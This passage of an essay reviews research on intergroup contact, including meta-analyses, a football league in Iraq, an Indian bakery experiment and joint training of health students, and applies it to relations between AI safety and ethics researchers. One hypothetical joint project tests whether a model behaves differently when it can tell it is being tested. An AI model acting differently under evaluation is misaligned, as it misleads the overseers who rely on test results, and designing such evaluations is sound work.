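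Counting only preregistered outcomes can also leave out real effects. In one Norwegian army experiment, men who had shared rooms with women during boot camp held more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later. The researchers had preregistered only the six-month measurement, so Lowe's average includes only the null result. Choices like this can change the average a lot. For 13 experiments that both Lowe and Clochard covered, Lowe's average was 0.04 SD and Clochard's was 0.12 SD.

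The 0.08 SD figure comes from 25 of the 41 experiments, which varied only contact with the outgroup, for example by comparing mixed sports teams with single-group ones. Another 22 comparisons compared a whole programme, including any training or lectures, with no programme. Their average effect was 0.13 SD, close to Clochard's 0.15 SD for registered experiments, which include both kinds of comparison. About 0.1 SD seems a fair summary of the preregistered evidence.

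Effects also vary from place to place. Lowe estimates that half of future programmes would have effects between roughly 0 and 0.15 SD, and that 95% would fall between −0.2 and 0.35 SD. About a quarter would do more harm than good. Most of these would do only slight harm, since −0.2 SD is the bottom of the 95% range, but a manager setting up a mixed team can't rule out making relations worse.

None of the 41 experiments studied contact between two academic fields. Most dealt with ethnicity, caste, immigration, religion or party politics. The only groups defined by their work were police officers and, in one Nigerian experiment, farmers and herders. Applying the average effect of 0.1 SD to safety and ethics researchers is therefore an extrapolation, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. These researchers' dislike of each other is probably milder than hatred between religious groups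 after a war, which might make it easier to reduce, but it also comes partly from real disagreements that friendly contact would not remove.

### Warmer feelings for teammates than for strangers

Most experiments don't ask participants how they feel about the particular people they met. A few asked this and also measured attitudes to the outgroup as a whole. In those, Lowe found that effects on attitudes to the whole outgroup were 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. Only six experiments of each type (contact alone and whole programmes) allow this comparison, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Clochard found a smaller gap in the same direction.

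In a football league in northern Iraq, for example, Christians warmed to their Muslim teammates but not to Muslim strangers. Mousa (2020) explains in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* that the all-Christian teams also received three new players, so every team had to absorb newcomers. The Muslim newcomers were as skilled as the Christian ones, and ISIS had driven them from their homes too.

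On the field, being on a mixed team raised the share of Christians willing to join another mixed team by 13 percentage points, the share voting for a Muslim opponent by 26 points, and the share training with Muslims six months later by 49 points. Keeping the same teammates doesn't fully explain the last gain, since 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

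Off the field, Mousa gave players $8 vouchers for a restaurant in Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and tracked who used them. She also invited the players and their families to a mixed dinner with traditional dancing, and let them give their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to a charity serving both religions. There was no detectable difference between players from mixed teams and the others on these tests either. Players from mixed teams were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians just as much for what Christians had suffered. They did, however, agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

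As Mousa suggests, part of the gap may exist because driving to Mosul is harder than voting for an opponent. The drive takes time and fuel and may be frightening, so a player could think better of Muslims in general and still not go. Mousa also found that players on mixed teams that reached the final behaved better towards Muslim strangers. She did not assign success at random, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the older idea that winning together strengthens the effect of contact.

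People may be right not to generalise much from a few teammates, since meeting three pleasant Muslims provides only weak evidence about millions of others. Alternatively, they may treat their teammates as exceptions even when they have met enough of them to know better. Lowe notes that researchers cannot yet tell these explanations apart.

Lowe and three colleagues assigned some Hindus to work with the same Muslim for six days, and others to work with a different Muslim each day. Those with a single partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those with several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour towards Muslims in general. If this carried over to research teams, placing one ethics researcher in a safety team for a year would be more likely to produce a friendship than to change what the team thinks of ethics researchers.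 Rotating six ethics researchers through the team would be more likely to change the team's beliefs, but less likely to produce friendships. The better arrangement would depend on whether the manager wants a good paper or better relations between the fields.

People can also learn from contact that the outgroup is more varied than they had thought. According to Lowe, this might be the most useful lesson for those who wrongly think the outgroup is all alike, but it would lead them to generalise less from each person they meet. A safety researcher who discovers that ethics researchers disagree with one another about catastrophic risk has corrected a mistaken belief, even if their average rating of the field stays the same.

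### Testing one condition at a time

Allport's theory predicts that programmes with equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities should do best. Lowe found 14 in-person experiments that met all four conditions and allowed a direct comparison of more and less contact. Their average effect was slightly smaller than the average for the whole set. Among those that also lasted at least four hours, the average effect was about 0.05 SD.

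Some of these experiments were intensive. Norwegian army recruits shared rooms for eight weeks, wore the same uniform, held the same rank and had to complete their tasks together under officers who approved of the arrangement. Contact with ethnic minorities improved the recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but it didn't change whether they thought immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomised the seating charts of schools with over two thousand pupils, who then spent several hundred hours beside their deskmates. The researchers found no detectable effect on discrimination or friendship between ethnic groups.

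Even more oddly, Clochard found that the more an experiment gave its participants common goals, the smaller its effect tended to be. To avoid relying on researchers' descriptions of their own work, Clochard had members of the public read how each experiment worked and rate how well it met each condition, from 0 to 100. In all but eight of the 61 papers, the researchers claim to have met at least one condition, but no experiment scored above 90 on any of them. Equal status had the lowest average, at about 60. Many of the programmes said to meet Allport's conditions probably met them only partly.

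A bigger problem is that experiments differ in many ways besides the conditions. Suppose contact between two hostile religious groups has an effect of −0.05 SD when their status is unequal and 0.05 SD when it is equal. Suppose also contact between mildly suspicious classmates has an effect of 0.10 SD even when their status is unequal. Equal status helps the religious groups by 0.10 SD. But a researcher who compared an equal-status programme for the religious groups with an unequal-status programme for the classmates would conclude that equal status makes contact *less* effective. Researchers who expect trouble may also take more care to create good conditions, which would make those conditions look useless or harmful.

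To find out whether a condition helps, researchers have to vary it at random within one experiment, so that the groups and setting are otherwise the same, and few have done this. Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2020) did it with cricket leagues in India. Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes to play in a league or to a control group that didn't play. He also randomly assigned the players to mixed or single-caste teams and chose their opponents at random. A player could therefore meet men from other castes as teammates, with a shared interest in winning, or as opponents.

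Having teammates from other castes led players to form more friendships across caste lines, trade more efficiently with other castes and favour their own caste less. When Lowe asked players to choose a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes picked about 50% more men from other castes than players on single-caste teams did. Facing opponents from other castes generally reduced interaction between castes and made trade less efficient, though the estimates were imprecise. Overall, taking part in a league still reduced the differences between castes.

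Lowe also paid some teams based on joint performance and others based on individual performance. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete with each other, but mixed teams improved relations about equally under both schemes. Working toward a common goal seems to help even when teammates compete somewhat. This suggests that arguing over first authorship of a joint paper is less likely to harm relations between researchers than competing for one grant as two separate teams, though nobody has tested this.

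Clochard doubts that anyone can change one condition without changing others. Opponents have less opportunity than teammates to become friends, their encounters are less pleasant, and they presumably spend less time talking. The cricket experiment is good evidence that being on the same side helps, but it can't show that the shared goal is the reason. Lowe's practical advice doesn't depend on whether it is. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he recommended group projects and "shared goals where they can succeed and fail together".

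Equal status is easier to isolate. In *Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico*, Greene, Rossiter and colleagues (2025) paired 2,454 Mexicans with a supporter of an opposing party for a short online task. The partners answered trivia questions and discussed whether people in Mexico care more about friendship or professional success. In some pairs, both people's answers counted equally towards a reward. In others, only one person's answers counted, and the other could only try to persuade them.

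Immediately afterwards, people in both kinds of pair behaved more tolerantly towards supporters of the other party. Three weeks later, the improvement remained only among those who had met as equals. Lowe suggests the conditions may affect how long an effect lasts more than how large it is at first. If so, a questionnaire at the end of a joint workshop would be a poor test of whether the two sides had equal standing, because people might leave satisfied either way. The status difference in Mexico was also tiny compared with the one that can arise in a laboratory where one group controls the budget.

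These results are compatible with the small average for programmes that meet all four conditions. Equal status or a common goal can make a given programme better than it would otherwise have been, while the programme still does little in total. The conditions help, but they are not enough to guarantee a large effect. (An experiment in an Indian factory varied how closely Hindu and Muslim workers had to coordinate, which bears on the cooperation condition.)

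### Conversations between political opponents

The Mexican experiment took place online, where contact seems to work better. In Lowe's collection, effects were about 0.25 SD larger in the seven online experiments than in the 34 in-person ones. In one online experiment, Americans discussed the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party. Three days later, they were 0.36 SD less hostile to that party than people who had written an essay about the election on their own.

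The effect may be larger in the online experiments because strangers feel less anxious typing than sitting face to face. But people who fill in a survey right after an online chat may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Six of the seven online experiments were also about party politics, so the larger effect might come from the kind of group rather than the medium. No experiment in Lowe's collection randomised whether people met online or in person.

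Political opponents are probably a better comparison for AI researchers than castes or religions, because they are divided partly by claims about the world. de Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute chats on a contentious issue and kept each person's opinion visible to the other throughout. Afterwards, people felt more sympathy for the other party's supporters and were more willing to talk to them, but their opinions on the issue did not change significantly. Sympathy increased less when the two people's opinions were further apart.

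In that experiment, contact thus affected dislike and willingness to cooperate but not agreement. That would be good enough for a mixed research team, but contact did least for the pairs who disagreed most. The improvement also may not last. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports an experiment in which people on opposite sides of Britain's vote to leave the European Union met online. The control group also had a pleasant interaction, and meeting someone from the other side had only a short-term benefit.

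The topic of conversation may matter more than contact with a member of the other group. In a Florida experiment that Lowe reanalysed, canvassers, some of them transgender, went door to door and talked with residents about either transgender people or recycling. The conversations about transgender people, which asked residents to consider another person's perspective, raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, though effects in later experiments were about half as large. Meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up but had no reliable effect after that. A joint team of safety and ethics researchers may therefore miss the most effective part of contact if its members never discuss why they chose their fields.

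### Programmes that backfired

Contact under poor conditions often makes relations worse, as it did for the opposing cricket players. Lowe describes two cases in which a well-designed programme also made relations worse, which is more surprising. Both involved young people.

In Lebanon, researchers assigned Lebanese and Syrian adolescents to mixed or single-nationality classes in a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The drop came from the Lebanese, who were the dominant group. They might have had enough of mixing for a while. If so, the result is less alarming, because they could be tired of mixing without disliking Syrians.

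The other case is a two-week youth camp for Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal. The organisers put the boys into teams of ten, with either five Muslims and five Hindus or two Muslims and eight Hindus. Boys with more teammates from the other religion were 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from that religion. Again the effect came from the dominant group, here the Hindus.

The camp as a whole nevertheless improved relations between the groups, by 0.15 SD for Hindus and 0.1 SD for Muslims on a combined measure, compared with boys who stayed at home. The campers' friendships across religious lines were still there a year later. The backfire therefore concerns the number of outgroup members on a team, not camp attendance itself. Lowe and his co-authors suspect that having a few Muslim teammates helped the Hindus and that having more did harm, but they couldn't test whether a few helped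 because every team was mixed. They found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive Indian identity had helped.

It isn't clear which AI researchers would count as the dominant group. The conference attendee who spoke of safety researchers' "money and presence" would presumably say they do. If safety researchers are dominant, a survey of a mixed team should report their answers separately, because the team average could improve even if contact made safety researchers' attitudes worse.

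*Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that bad encounters have a stronger effect than good ones, especially when people have the opportunity and motivation to avoid contact. Researchers usually have that opportunity because, unlike recruits who share a barracks, they can stop answering emails from the other field after an argument.

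Some harms of contact would look like successes on a questionnaire about prejudice. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* pools 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, with more than 213,000 participants. Participants who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less inclined to take collective action. The correlations were tiny (around −0.07), and contact may not have caused them. Ethics researchers are not a disadvantaged group in the same sense, but the equivalent harm in a mixed team would be that they stop objecting when a company treats people unfairly.

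### Surveys and long-term contact

Pettigrew continued to support contact theory after the first doubts were raised. In 2021 he called it "one of the best-supported theories in social psychology", in a passage that Lowe quotes. Defenders of the theory can fairly object that preregistered experiments are only a narrow part of the evidence. The typical experiment in Lowe's collection involved one hour of contact, and half of the programmes introduced each participant to a single member of the outgroup. Friendship is central to Pettigrew's account of why contact works, and it takes longer than an hour to form. Researchers can randomise seating but not close friendships that last ten years, so they need surveys to study those friendships.

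Evidence from outside the laboratory is also favourable. Lemmer and Wagner (2015), in *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab*, pooled 123 comparisons from real-world programmes and found that ethnic attitudes improved. The improvement persisted in the 25 comparisons with a measurement at least a month later. *Intergroup Contact And Its Effects On Discriminatory Attitudes* (2025) studies everyday contact between neighbours, using a slum relocation scheme in India that assigned them at random. Residents with more neighbours from other castes trusted other castes more and were more supportive of marriage between castes. Because the assignment was random, self-selection can't explain the result.

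Other parts of the defence are weaker. Pettigrew and Tropp argued that the more rigorous studies in their collection showed larger effects, and Pettigrew repeated this in 2016. Paluck and colleagues found the reverse when they looked at preregistered experiments. Neither Lowe nor Clochard found that longer programmes had larger effects. A job-training course in Afghanistan gave locals and migrants over three hundred hours together but had no effect on how the locals saw or treated migrants, even eight months after it ended.

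The surveys show that people with long-standing friends in another group are less prejudiced, and the friendships probably cause some of that difference, so it isn't all selection. This evidence is relevant to two researchers who choose to work together and continue for years. Assigning eight people to a joint project is much more like the experiments, so a manager who does this should expect an effect closer to 0.1 SD than to 0.4 SD.

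The experiments may still miss changes that spread through a community. Most assign individuals to contact and compare them with other individuals, often from the same school or village. If the participants influence their neighbours, the comparison group improves too, and the measured effect shrinks. In the Nigerian experiment with farmers and herders, which Lowe also describes, researchers avoided this by assigning whole communities, ten to a program and five to none. In the ten, mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, residents held public forums about the conflict, and community leaders received mediation.

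After 18 months, people in the ten communities had better attitudes to the other group and felt safer, and herders visited the farmers' markets more often. Most residents had taken no part in the committees or forums. The money and mediation may explain much of the improvement, and fifteen communities is a small sample. In Lebanon, researchers surveyed the adolescents' parents and found mostly no change. One difference is that everyone in a Nigerian village could see the new borehole and knew who had built it, while people outside a support class don't see what happens in it. A joint safety and ethics project might also need a result that both fields can see and use before it affects anyone outside the team.

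## Hindu and Muslim workers on mixed factory teams

Allport's cooperation condition requires people to depend on each other, but some jobs require this every minute and others only a few times a day. An experiment in an Indian bakery plant suggests that this difference matters a lot. Where the work required constant coordination, Hindus on mixed teams became more comfortable with Muslim colleagues, but their teams produced less at first. Where people could work mostly on their own, mixing had no clear effect on output or attitudes.

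The economist Arkadev Ghosh ran the experiment from November 2019 to March 2020 and published the results as *Religious Divisions and Production Technology* in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Ghosh 2025). The detailed figures below come from the July 2023 draft (Ghosh 2023) and may differ slightly from the published ones.

### Conveyor belts and mixing rooms

The plant makes packaged baked goods on six production lines, each divided into sections such as mixing, baking and packing. In every section, research assistants timed how many minutes out of ten the workers had to coordinate directly to keep production going. Most sections scored either at least nine or about two or less. Ghosh classed those at nine or above as highly interdependent.

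On a conveyor belt, each worker collects every second or third item. If one man falls behind, the supervisor has to slow the belt for everyone. Nobody can take a break unless a teammate covers for him. In a mixing room, one man weighs the ingredients, another arranges the flour buckets and a third runs the machine. They need each other from time to time, but a slow worker doesn't immediately hold up the rest.

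Ghosh randomly assigned 586 men, 480 Hindus and 106 Muslims, to 113 section teams and kept the teams together for four months. Some teams were entirely Hindu, and in the others 35–40% of the workers were Muslim. Each line had mixed teams either in all its highly interdependent sections or in all its other sections. The men could tell their teammates' religion from the names on the posted team lists.

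Ghosh randomized the mixing but not the tasks, since over 90% of the men stayed in the section where they already worked. But tolerant workers had little chance to choose the tasks that required closer teamwork, because the plant had filled vacancies from a queue of applicants. Both kinds of task also paid the same flat monthly wage.

### The early loss of output

Lines with mixed teams in the highly interdependent sections produced about 5% less over the four months than lines with mixed teams elsewhere. The gap fell from more than 20% at the start to less than 1% by the end of the fourth month.

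No line was entirely Hindu, so this comparison can't show where the loss arose. To find out, Ghosh used the daily marks out of five that supervisors gave each section. In highly interdependent tasks, mixed teams scored 0.036 points lower than all-Hindu teams doing the same job. In the other tasks, they scored 0.014 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the line output. The difference between the two kinds of task was not statistically significant on the raw ratings (p = 0.30), though it came close when Ghosh compared how often teams scored above the median (p = 0.05). The mixed teams also recovered unevenly in highly interdependent tasks, where their deficit was 0.10 points in the first 25 days, disappeared by the third month, returned at 0.06 points, and ended at 0.02. The affected lines fairly clearly lost output and then recovered,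 but it is less clear that every mixed team improved steadily.

Mixed teams had more friction in both kinds of task. Men on mixed teams were about four percentage points more likely to say that a given teammate had not done his share of the work, and four points more likely to say that he had blamed them for poor work. The increase in blame was larger in the less interdependent tasks, but output in the mixing room still held up, probably because arguments there don't slow the machine.

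Violence outside the plant may also have affected the mixed teams. Violent protests over a citizenship law broke out in the district in December 2019, and Hindus and Muslims fought in Delhi the following February. On the days of this violence, mixed teams' ratings were about 0.1 points lower than all-Hindu teams' in both kinds of task, although both estimates are imprecise. If the effect is real, working separately doesn't fully protect a mixed group from conflict between its members' communities.

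Studies of other Indian factories disagree about whether caste diversity lowers output. Afridi, Dhillon and Sharma (2024), in *The ties that bind us*, found that garment workers produced more when more of their colleagues came from their own caste. But Srivastava (2025) found that team output rose by 5% when a manufacturing firm gave lower-caste employees more of the invitations to refer new workers. The gain came mainly from fewer people leaving, and the teams were no less cohesive. A mixed team may therefore produce less at first, but not necessarily.

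### Better attitudes among Hindus

After the four months, Ghosh's team reached 546 of the men by phone. The analysis of attitudes covers only the 448 Hindus among them, because every Muslim had worked on a mixed team, leaving no comparison group. The table shows the effect of working on a mixed rather than an all-Hindu team, with each answer converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Hindus' answers | Highly interdependent tasks | Other tasks | p-value for the difference |
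|---|---|---|---|
| Always comfortable taking orders from Muslims | +17 | +2 | 0.11 |
| Comfortable communicating with Muslims | +18 | −8 | Below 0.01 |
| Willing to join a mixed team in future | +17 | +2 | 0.07 |

All three improvements in the highly interdependent tasks are statistically significant, and none of the effects in the other tasks is. The first improvement is roughly 0.4 SD, well above the average of 0.08 SD in Lowe's collection. The difference between the two kinds of task is less certain, since it is clear only for the question about communicating.

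Some of the men may have told the interviewer what they thought he wanted to hear. That wouldn't easily explain the contrast, because Hindus in the mixing rooms had the same reason to be polite. The men also had some reason to be honest, because the interviewers told them that the research team would keep their answers about future teams in mind.

A more serious problem is that the mixed teams differed in size. Those doing highly interdependent tasks had between seven and eight men on average, including two or three Muslims, while the others had three or four men, often with only one Muslim. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Learning About Outgroups* (2024) that working with several Muslims corrects Hindus' beliefs about Muslim strangers more than working with one does, so part of the improvement on the conveyor belts could come from meeting more Muslims. Ghosh checked whether team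 size explained the results for ratings, but not for attitudes.

The survey also covers only attitudes at work. The preregistered plan, *Worker Heterogeneity and Firm Productivity* (Ghosh, 2019), included a test of implicit bias, laboratory games and questions about politics in the final measurements, but the pandemic reduced these to a phone survey. A Hindu who will take orders from a Muslim supervisor may still not want a Muslim neighbour, as Mousa's results with footballers suggest.

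But contact at work can have wider effects. Jensen, in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, describes an experiment that paired Hindu applicants for call-centre jobs with either a Hindu or a Muslim partner for training and placement. A year later, those with Muslim partners had more positive attitudes to Muslims and were more likely to say that Muslims faced discrimination. The views of their close friends and relatives had changed in the same direction, though less, even though these friends and relatives reported no extra contact with Muslims themselves.

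### Why the teams recovered

Ghosh's explanation starts from the two groups' unequal experience of working with each other. Before the experiment, about half of the Hindus worked in all-Hindu teams, while every Muslim already worked with Hindus. Ghosh assumes that many Hindus wrongly expected Muslims to be less hard-working, and that Muslims had no such misconception about Hindus.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter only in interdependent work. Suppose a Hindu and a Muslim work as a pair. They have a 90% chance of a good day if both work hard, 50% if one does, and 30% if neither does. A good day is worth 10 units to each man, and working hard takes away 3. If his partner works hard, a man's own effort raises the chance of a good day by 40 percentage points, worth 4 units, so he gains by working hard. If his partner slacks, his effort adds only 20 points, worth 2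 units, so he is better off slacking too. The Hindu will therefore work hard only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the Muslim is working hard.

If the Hindu worker starts out only 25% confident, he slacks. The Muslim worker can also slack, or he can work hard and lose 1 unit a day. If he works hard, good days come more often than the Hindu worker would expect from a lazy partner, and the Hindu worker gradually becomes more confident. Three good days in a row would raise his confidence from 25% to about 61%, but bad days lower it again, so the change usually takes longer. Once both work hard, each is 3 units a day better off than when both slacked. The Muslim worker makes up for his early losses only if the pair stays together long enough.

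In the mixing room, by contrast, one worker's effort is worth about the same whatever the others do. A low opinion of Muslims therefore gives Hindu workers no reason to slack, and Muslim workers gain little by changing that opinion.

Several findings fit this account. Mixed teams lost output mainly when their Hindu members had rarely worked with Muslims before. Hindus were about nine percentage points more likely to accuse a Muslim teammate of low effort than a Hindu one. Yet Muslims were about five points more likely than Hindus to be willing to give up their own breaks for a teammate.

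The evidence on breaks fits Ghosh's account less well on closer inspection. The account predicts that Muslims would make such sacrifices mainly in highly interdependent work, where they have most to gain. But when the teammate was a Hindu, Muslims were 15 points more willing than Hindus to give up a break in the less interdependent tasks. In the more interdependent tasks, the gap was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps Muslims were more generous, or more anxious to avoid trouble with the majority.

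The most obvious alternative explanation is that the Muslim workers were less productive. They had about a year less schooling than the Hindus and two years less experience at the plant. But if they were less productive, output should have fallen in the mixing rooms too, and this wouldn't explain why the Hindus' past experience mattered so much. Muslims were also as likely to have been promoted as Hindus with similar schooling and experience. Because there were no all-Muslim teams, Ghosh can't rule this explanation out completely, but it looks unlikely.

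Language is an even less likely cause, since most of the men came from the same district and spoke the same language. Adjusting to new teammates isn't the whole explanation either, because mixed and all-Hindu teams had similar shares of them.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to separate from plain dislike. The loss appeared only in teams whose Hindu members gave more support to the Hindu nationalist BJP or to a citizenship register that critics consider anti-Muslim. Friendship could also matter, since men who know each other socially may cover for each other more readily. A team could recover because its members learn that their beliefs were wrong, because they come to like each other, or both. I put more weight on the finding that Hindus' attitudes improved in the closer work than on any one explanation for it.

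### A shared office and a shared evaluation

A manager who looks only at output has a reason to mix people where doing so doesn't reduce it. In a World Bank blog post, *Hindu-Muslim relations in an Indian factory*, Ghosh warns that firms may then integrate only the jobs where integration does little to improve attitudes. Research managers could easily do the same. They would naturally try a joint seminar or a shared office first, because neither delays anyone's paper.

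Nobody has repeated the experiment with researchers, but its results suggest that sharing an office would probably do little to change what safety and ethics researchers think of each other's fields. Two researchers who sit together but work on separate projects depend on each other even less than the men in the mixing room, who had to produce the same dough.

Now suppose the ethics researcher and the safety researcher have to build one evaluation of a model that advises officials on benefit claims, to find out whether it treats claimants fairly and whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The ethics researcher has to work out with claimants which mistakes do serious harm. The safety researcher has to build test cases that the model can't distinguish from real ones. They can't score any answers until they agree on a scoring guide. If the factory findings apply here,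 they will be slower at first than two safety researchers would be, and each may blame the other for the delay, but they are more likely to end up with a better opinion of each other's field.

The project would have to last long enough for this to happen. Over four months in the factory, each line's team worked roughly 68 recorded shifts together. Two researchers who meet once a week would need more than a year to meet that many times. A manager who reviews the project after six weeks might see only the drawbacks. And if both researchers know the project will end after three months, neither has much reason to learn the other's methods.

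The burden may also fall mainly on whoever is outnumbered. The only ethics researcher on a safety team might spend evenings learning the team's software, while colleagues wonder why their interviews are taking so long.

Unlike factory workers, researchers can also split the job into separate chapters, and they would be most tempted to do so in the first weeks, when working together is hardest. A slow start wouldn't prove prejudice, since people from different disciplines find it harder to coordinate even when they like each other.

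The analogy is weakest on what counts as output. Everyone in the plant agreed on what a packed box was, so a good day was evidence that the whole team had worked. Research teams may have no such measure. The safety researcher might see three weeks of interviews with claimants as three weeks without progress, and the ethics researcher might think the same of ten thousand automatically generated test cases. Each would then mistake the other's hard work for a run of bad days, and the kind of learning that may have improved Hindus' opinion of Muslims would worsen the researchers' opinions of each other. They could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on what the finished evaluation must contain, though that may be the hardest thing to agree on.

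Safety and ethics researchers may also doubt each other for reasons unrelated to effort. An ethics researcher can think work on catastrophic risk is a distraction while accepting that a colleague works hard at it.

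## Medical, nursing and social work students taught together

Doctors, nurses and social workers do different jobs and are trained to notice different things about the same patient. This makes them a closer match for safety and ethics researchers than the men in the bakery, who did the same jobs but differed in religion. The three professions also differ in pay and prestige. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Bristol used contact theory to design joint courses for students of these professions, and the students' opinions of each other improved within days. A later course at the University of Birmingham lasted two years, but the students' opinions of each other hardly changed.

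### Two and a half days at Bristol

The Bristol courses brought final-year medical students together with students of social work or nursing. Attendance was compulsory, and the shared teaching totalled at most two and a half days. *Understanding interprofessional education as an intergroup encounter* (Carpenter and Dickinson, 2016) describes how the organisers tried to build in each of Allport's conditions. To show that the authorities supported the course, the head of the relevant department spoke at the opening session. To establish equal status, the organisers told each group how the other had been educated and pointed out that everyone was in the last year of training. To have students cooperate on a common goal, they paired one from each profession to plan how they would handle a case. A doctor led each event jointly with a social worker or nurse.

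*Shared learning for doctors and social workers* (Carpenter and Hewstone, 1996) lists alcohol abuse, psychiatric emergencies and deliberate self-harm among the topics, all of which both professions would meet at work. A patient who has taken an overdose needs medical treatment and perhaps somewhere safe to live, so neither a medical student nor a social work student could easily plan the whole response alone.

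The organisers also used some conditions that Hewstone and the psychologist Rupert Brown had added to Allport's list in 1986. Participants should expect the contact to go well, their joint work should succeed, they should discuss differences as well as similarities, and they should see each other as typical of their groups. The organisers therefore advertised the course as enjoyable, and the leaders praised students' ideas. They also asked students to speak or act "as a doctor" or "as a social worker" throughout, so that partners would stay aware of each other's professions.

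To measure stereotypes, Carpenter and Hewstone asked 85 medical and social work students to rate their own profession, the other profession, and how they thought the other profession saw theirs. By the end of the joint teaching, social work students rated medical students as more caring and less detached, and medical students rated social workers as less dithering and as having more life experience. Each profession also came to see the other as more competent. Carpenter found that attitudes improved among 39 medical and nursing students too.

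*Intergroup Contact Between Professional Groups* (Hewstone, Carpenter and colleagues, 1994) compared two of these programmes for doctors and social workers. Opinions changed more in the longer one, where each participant worked with several people from the other profession instead of a single partner. Similarly, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues found that working with several Muslims corrected Hindus' beliefs about Muslim strangers more than working with one did. At Bristol, however, the extra time could also explain the difference.

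These results are weaker than they look. Dickinson (2003) points out in *Interprofessional education for community mental health* that none of the Bristol studies had a control group or followed the students into their jobs. The students filled in the final ratings just after a course that a senior professor had told them was important, so some may have given favourable answers out of politeness. Those who thought the course had best met the conditions also tended to change most, but someone who enjoyed the course might answer every question more favourably. Attitudes got worse in 19% of cases. Some of these changes were probably random variation in how people fill in questionnaires, and some of the improvements may have been too, but without a control group we can't tell how many.

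### Why opinions barely moved at Birmingham

The Birmingham course began in 1997 and trained people who already worked in community mental health services. They attended one day a week, and many continued into a second year. Dickinson studied the first year for her doctoral thesis. Of the 143 people who enrolled in three successive intakes, 81 finished the first year and completed questionnaires at its start and end. The 81 included 52 nurses, 12 occupational therapists and 7 social workers.

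They rated five mental health professions on six qualities, such as leadership and practical skills. At the start, they thought psychiatrists and psychologists had plenty of academic rigour but little practical skill or life experience, and that occupational therapists were practical but weak leaders. A year later, none of their ratings of other professions had changed significantly. In interviews, an occupational therapist complained that someone on the course always made a joke about basket weaving and always got a laugh.

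With only seven social workers, Dickinson could have missed a modest change in their opinions. But there were enough nurses to detect a moderate change, and their opinions didn't shift either.

Her interviews suggest that one reason is that many students liked their classmates but didn't think they were typical. A social worker said of the nurses on the course that "you come across the feeling 'are these real nurses'". An occupational therapist thought these nurses were climbing out of a hole while many other nurses were still at the bottom. Some students did find their classmates typical, but often only of community staff, not hospital staff. If a social worker decides that the friendly, open-minded nurse beside her is an exception, she has no reason to change her opinion of nurses in general.

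The students were probably right about this. They had chosen to apply for a demanding course that stressed working with other professions. People who disliked that idea presumably didn't apply, whereas at Bristol the whole year group had to attend.

A second reason is that the students had few classmates from the professions they thought least of. Only one psychiatrist and two psychologists enrolled in the three intakes, and only one of the psychologists finished the first year. Other psychiatrists and psychologists came as visiting lecturers, and the staff introduced them as experts. Dickinson suspects that this reinforced their reputation for academic rigour and leadership.

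The teaching also gave students little to do together. Dickinson sat in on nine days of one intake's classes and found that lectures took up much of the time. When students split into small groups, they usually joined the people sitting nearest, who were often colleagues they had travelled with that morning. Nobody asked them to speak as members of their profession, and the teachers emphasised the values that all the professions supposedly shared.

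Many students spent the day with people they already knew. Carpenter and Dickinson later wrote that students had stuck with their own professions, but the questionnaires suggest that they stuck even more with the people they worked with. On a seven-point scale, students' average agreement was 4.7 that workmates kept together and 3.9 that members of the same profession did.

Oddly, the students themselves thought the course had met most of the conditions. They gave it 5.6 out of 7 for working together as equals, 5.9 for a cooperative atmosphere and 5.3 for successful joint work. Dickinson's explanation is that they interacted so little in their professional roles that there was not much chance for either cooperation or competition. People who listen politely to the same lecture may well describe the atmosphere as cooperative. A manager who wants to know whether a mixed team meets Allport's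 conditions should therefore watch it at work as well as survey its members.

After hearing about these problems, the staff rewrote at least one module so that students had to work with people they didn't know and discuss what was distinctive about each profession. Dickinson observed the new module with the last of the three intakes and found it much livelier. She suggests that later students might show the improvement that the earlier ones lacked. But a first look at her data showed no substantial differences between the intakes, including the last. This is some evidence that the teaching alone was not to blame, though only 27 of the 81 people were in the last intake and the new module was a small part of their year.

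Experience may matter as much as course design. The Bristol students had not started their careers, so a few days with a likeable social worker could make up much of what they knew about social workers. The Birmingham students had been in their professions for at least two years, and many had worked alongside the other professions for much longer. A nurse who has dealt with forty social workers would have little reason to change her opinion after meeting four more. Dickinson also suggests that the stereotypes may have been partly accurate, since psychiatrists do spend longer at university than occupational therapists.

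The two courses differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The effect of experience is fairly encouraging for AI researchers. Safety and ethics researchers mostly don't write together, so many of them may know the other field mainly from papers and social media. In that respect they are more like the Bristol students than like a nurse who has attended ward meetings for ten years.

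### Separate professions or a shared identity

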